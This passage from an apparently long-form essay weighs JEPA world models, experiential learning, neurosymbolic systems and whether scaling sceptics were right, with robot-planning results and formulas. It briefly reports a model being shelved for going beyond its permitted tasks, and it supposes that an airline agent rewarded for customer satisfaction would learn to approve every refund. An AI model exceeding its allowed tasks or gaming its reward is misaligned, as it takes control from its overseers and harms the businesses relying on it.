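A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. LeCun's version is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of the next video frame rather than every pixel. The summary is a list of numbers that can leave out details such as the exact flutter of a curtain. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, cites work suggesting that JEPA is useful for planning because it predicts this summary and because the prediction takes a robot's action into account.

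Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of the idea. The developers first trained a network with about a billion parameters, the *encoder*, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network, the *predictor*, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor learned to work out the next summary from the current one and the arm's movement. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the robot then chooses each movement:

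1. The encoder summarises the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. The software generates 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the summary that would follow each movement.
4. The software measures the distance from each predicted summary to the goal by adding up the differences between their numbers.
5. It generates new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
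6. The robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

If the goal's summary were (3, 5), the robot would choose a movement leading to (2, 5), which is a distance of 1 from the goal, over one leading to (0, 4), which is a distance of 4. Real summaries contain hundreds of thousands of numbers.

The team tried the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate human demonstrations:

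| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box to a position | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 also planned faster than Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took 16 seconds to choose each movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though it evaluated ten times as many options.

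These are good results for so little robot data, but the robot is far from reliable. A success rate of 80% in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even if the true rate is 80%, the robot would successfully move five cups in a row only about a third of the time. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked, and for the pick-and-place tasks they gave the robot pictures of two intermediate stages.

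They also report that JEPA's prediction errors accumulate when it plans many steps ahead, because it feeds its predictions back in as inputs, as language models do. LeCun has criticized language models for the same problem. The robot limits the accumulated error by looking again after every movement, much as an airline's agent can check the database after every change.

Later work suggests that world models need scale too. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error followed a scaling law,

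L = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where C is training compute and E is again the error that no amount of compute removes. The γ term lets the rate of improvement change as compute grows. Success at planning tasks rose predictably as well. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could handle objects in tasks that required planning ahead. On real robots, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones held on. This is unusually direct evidence that size can make an agent more dependable, although the larger models also used more training compute.

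Design still mattered. Zholus and colleagues found that their predictors improved steadily with size when they used the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but not with the V-JEPA 2 encoder. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organised the summary around separate objects. Its model completed 86.1% of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1.

Success still depends heavily on familiar conditions. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that one compact model succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on 20 simulated tasks in a clean setting, but in only 56.5% when conditions varied at random. Training it on 50 tasks instead of 20 lowered the success rate under varied conditions to 49.9%.

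None of this shows that a world model would help with refunds. In principle, it could predict what a booking will look like after each change, so an agent could reject a bad plan before acting on it. According to Transformer, LeCun's company hopes to model cause and effect outside the physical world too, but so far such planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks. The case for world models would be much weaker if language models became dependable on long tasks without them.

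### Learning from experience

Language models learn mostly from what people have written. Some researchers, including Sutton, want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Transformer uses driving to illustrate both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Waymo's cars, which learn from real and simulated driving, can carry passengers without a driver, but they have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. Florida requires a learner to drive for 50 hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far.

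The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the cars and human learners. Much of that distance was ordinary service, from which the cars may have learned little, and a learner driver has already spent more than 15 years seeing the world. Still, it shows why critics want systems that learn from their own experience and need less of it.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent often finds out only at the end whether it did well. A *value function* estimates along the way how likely the agent is to succeed. Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method for learning one in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, when there is no reward until the end,

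new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate),

where α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose the airline's agent estimates a 60% chance of handling a request correctly. It then looks up the flight, sees that the airline cancelled it, and raises the estimate to 80%. With α at 0.1, the training software raises the estimate for the earlier situation to 62%. It can also reward the lookup straight away, without waiting to see whether the refund was right.

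Sutskever expects value functions to become important, but he thinks anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly. If he is right, they are equivalent to more compute, like the architectural improvements that researchers measure as compute-equivalent gains.

*CLaaS* applies the wider idea to language models by training them on feedback they receive after deployment, while rehearsing earlier experiences to limit forgetting. The approach depends on the quality of the feedback. For example, an airline's agent rewarded for satisfying customers would soon learn to approve every refund.

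### Combining networks with rules

A *neurosymbolic* system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules that a program can apply exactly. At the airline, the network could read a customer's message and fill in a form with the fare class, cancellation reason, date and price. An ordinary program would then calculate the refund, always giving the same answer for the same form.

This removes mistakes in applying the rules but not in reading the message. If the network fills in each of the four fields correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole form is correct only 92% of the time. The method also needs rules that somebody can write down. Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s interviewed doctors and turned their knowledge of infections into hundreds of if-then rules. The resulting program lacked any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into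 words.

The warning in Sutton's essay against building human knowledge into AI applies less to fare rules. People invented those rules, so an airline gains nothing by having a network rediscover them. Agent developers already use a simple version of the neurosymbolic approach when they have the scaffold block refunds above a set amount. A neurosymbolic system would be less useful where the rules are vague, such as an airline's promise of "reasonable" compensation.

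The evidence in Marcus's post is that Meta's latest model was good but not great and that Elon Musk admitted his company xAI was "not built right first time around". Neither case shows that scale was the problem, since the companies could have chosen poor data or methods. Even a clear failure of scaling wouldn't show that rules are the remedy, and Marcus offers no results for neurosymbolic systems in the post.

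### The record of predictions

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated what language models would learn to do. Hotz admitted in 2023 that he had expected "real limits to how good autocomplete could get" and that it had surpassed his expectations. nost expected larger models to improve little at abstract reasoning, but models have since become much better at mathematics. LeCun used a formula to suggest that long answers would almost certainly go wrong, but agents have progressed from tasks that take humans minutes to tasks that take hours.

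GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is harder to interpret. Working out the rules of a new game seems close to the kind of generalisation that Sutskever found lacking. But he was talking about how *efficiently* people learn, and a score on the games doesn't measure how much training the model needed to achieve it.

Predictions that making agents more capable would make them dependable have fared worse. janus thought usefulness might jump suddenly, and this may have happened in some kinds of programming. But in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, reliability lagged well behind accuracy, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond its permitted tasks.

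The alternatives haven't delivered reliability either. Marcus made his proposals in 2020, and six years later the strongest results for world models come from moving cups and boxes. This is weak evidence against the alternatives, because companies have spent far more on language models. Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that there are now more companies than ideas.

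### New ideas or scaling under another name?

Whether the sceptics were right depends largely on whether reinforcement learning and inference-time reasoning count as new ideas or as more scaling. Sutskever told Patel that companies were scaling reinforcement learning, then said he "wouldn't even call it scaling", and then called the distinction ambiguous.

| Claim | If they count as scaling | If they count as new ideas |
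|---|---|---|
| Hotz, 2023: OpenAI needed something other than a bigger model | Right about size, wrong about scaling in general | Right |
| nost, 2021: larger models would gain little in abstract reasoning | Wrong about scaling in general | Largely right about models that only predict text |
| Sutskever, 2025: the age of scaling is ending | Too early, because companies had found something else to scale | Right, but about a year late |

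The last verdict is "late" because laboratories began shifting compute towards reinforcement learning and reasoning around September 2024, during what Sutskever calls the age of scaling.

One way to judge whether a method is a new idea is to ask whether a laboratory could have got the same result by spending more on its existing methods. For reasoning models the answer seems to be no, since GPT-4.5 had extra initial training but still did far worse than the small o3-mini in competition mathematics. By this test, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new idea, at least for language models.

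Once the idea worked, however, much of the further improvement came from using more compute on it. The same thing happened with JEPA, which began as an alternative to scaling and now has its own scaling law. A good idea often changes what is worth scaling, so it makes little sense to treat new ideas and scale as alternatives.

This also makes LeCun's claim hard to test. A language model that reasons at length, learns from simulated customers and updates its own memory would still predict tokens, so supporters of scaling could call it a scaled-up language model. LeCun could say that it took several new ideas to build. A prediction about scaling can be proved wrong only if the person making it says in advance which parts of the model's design and training must stay the same.
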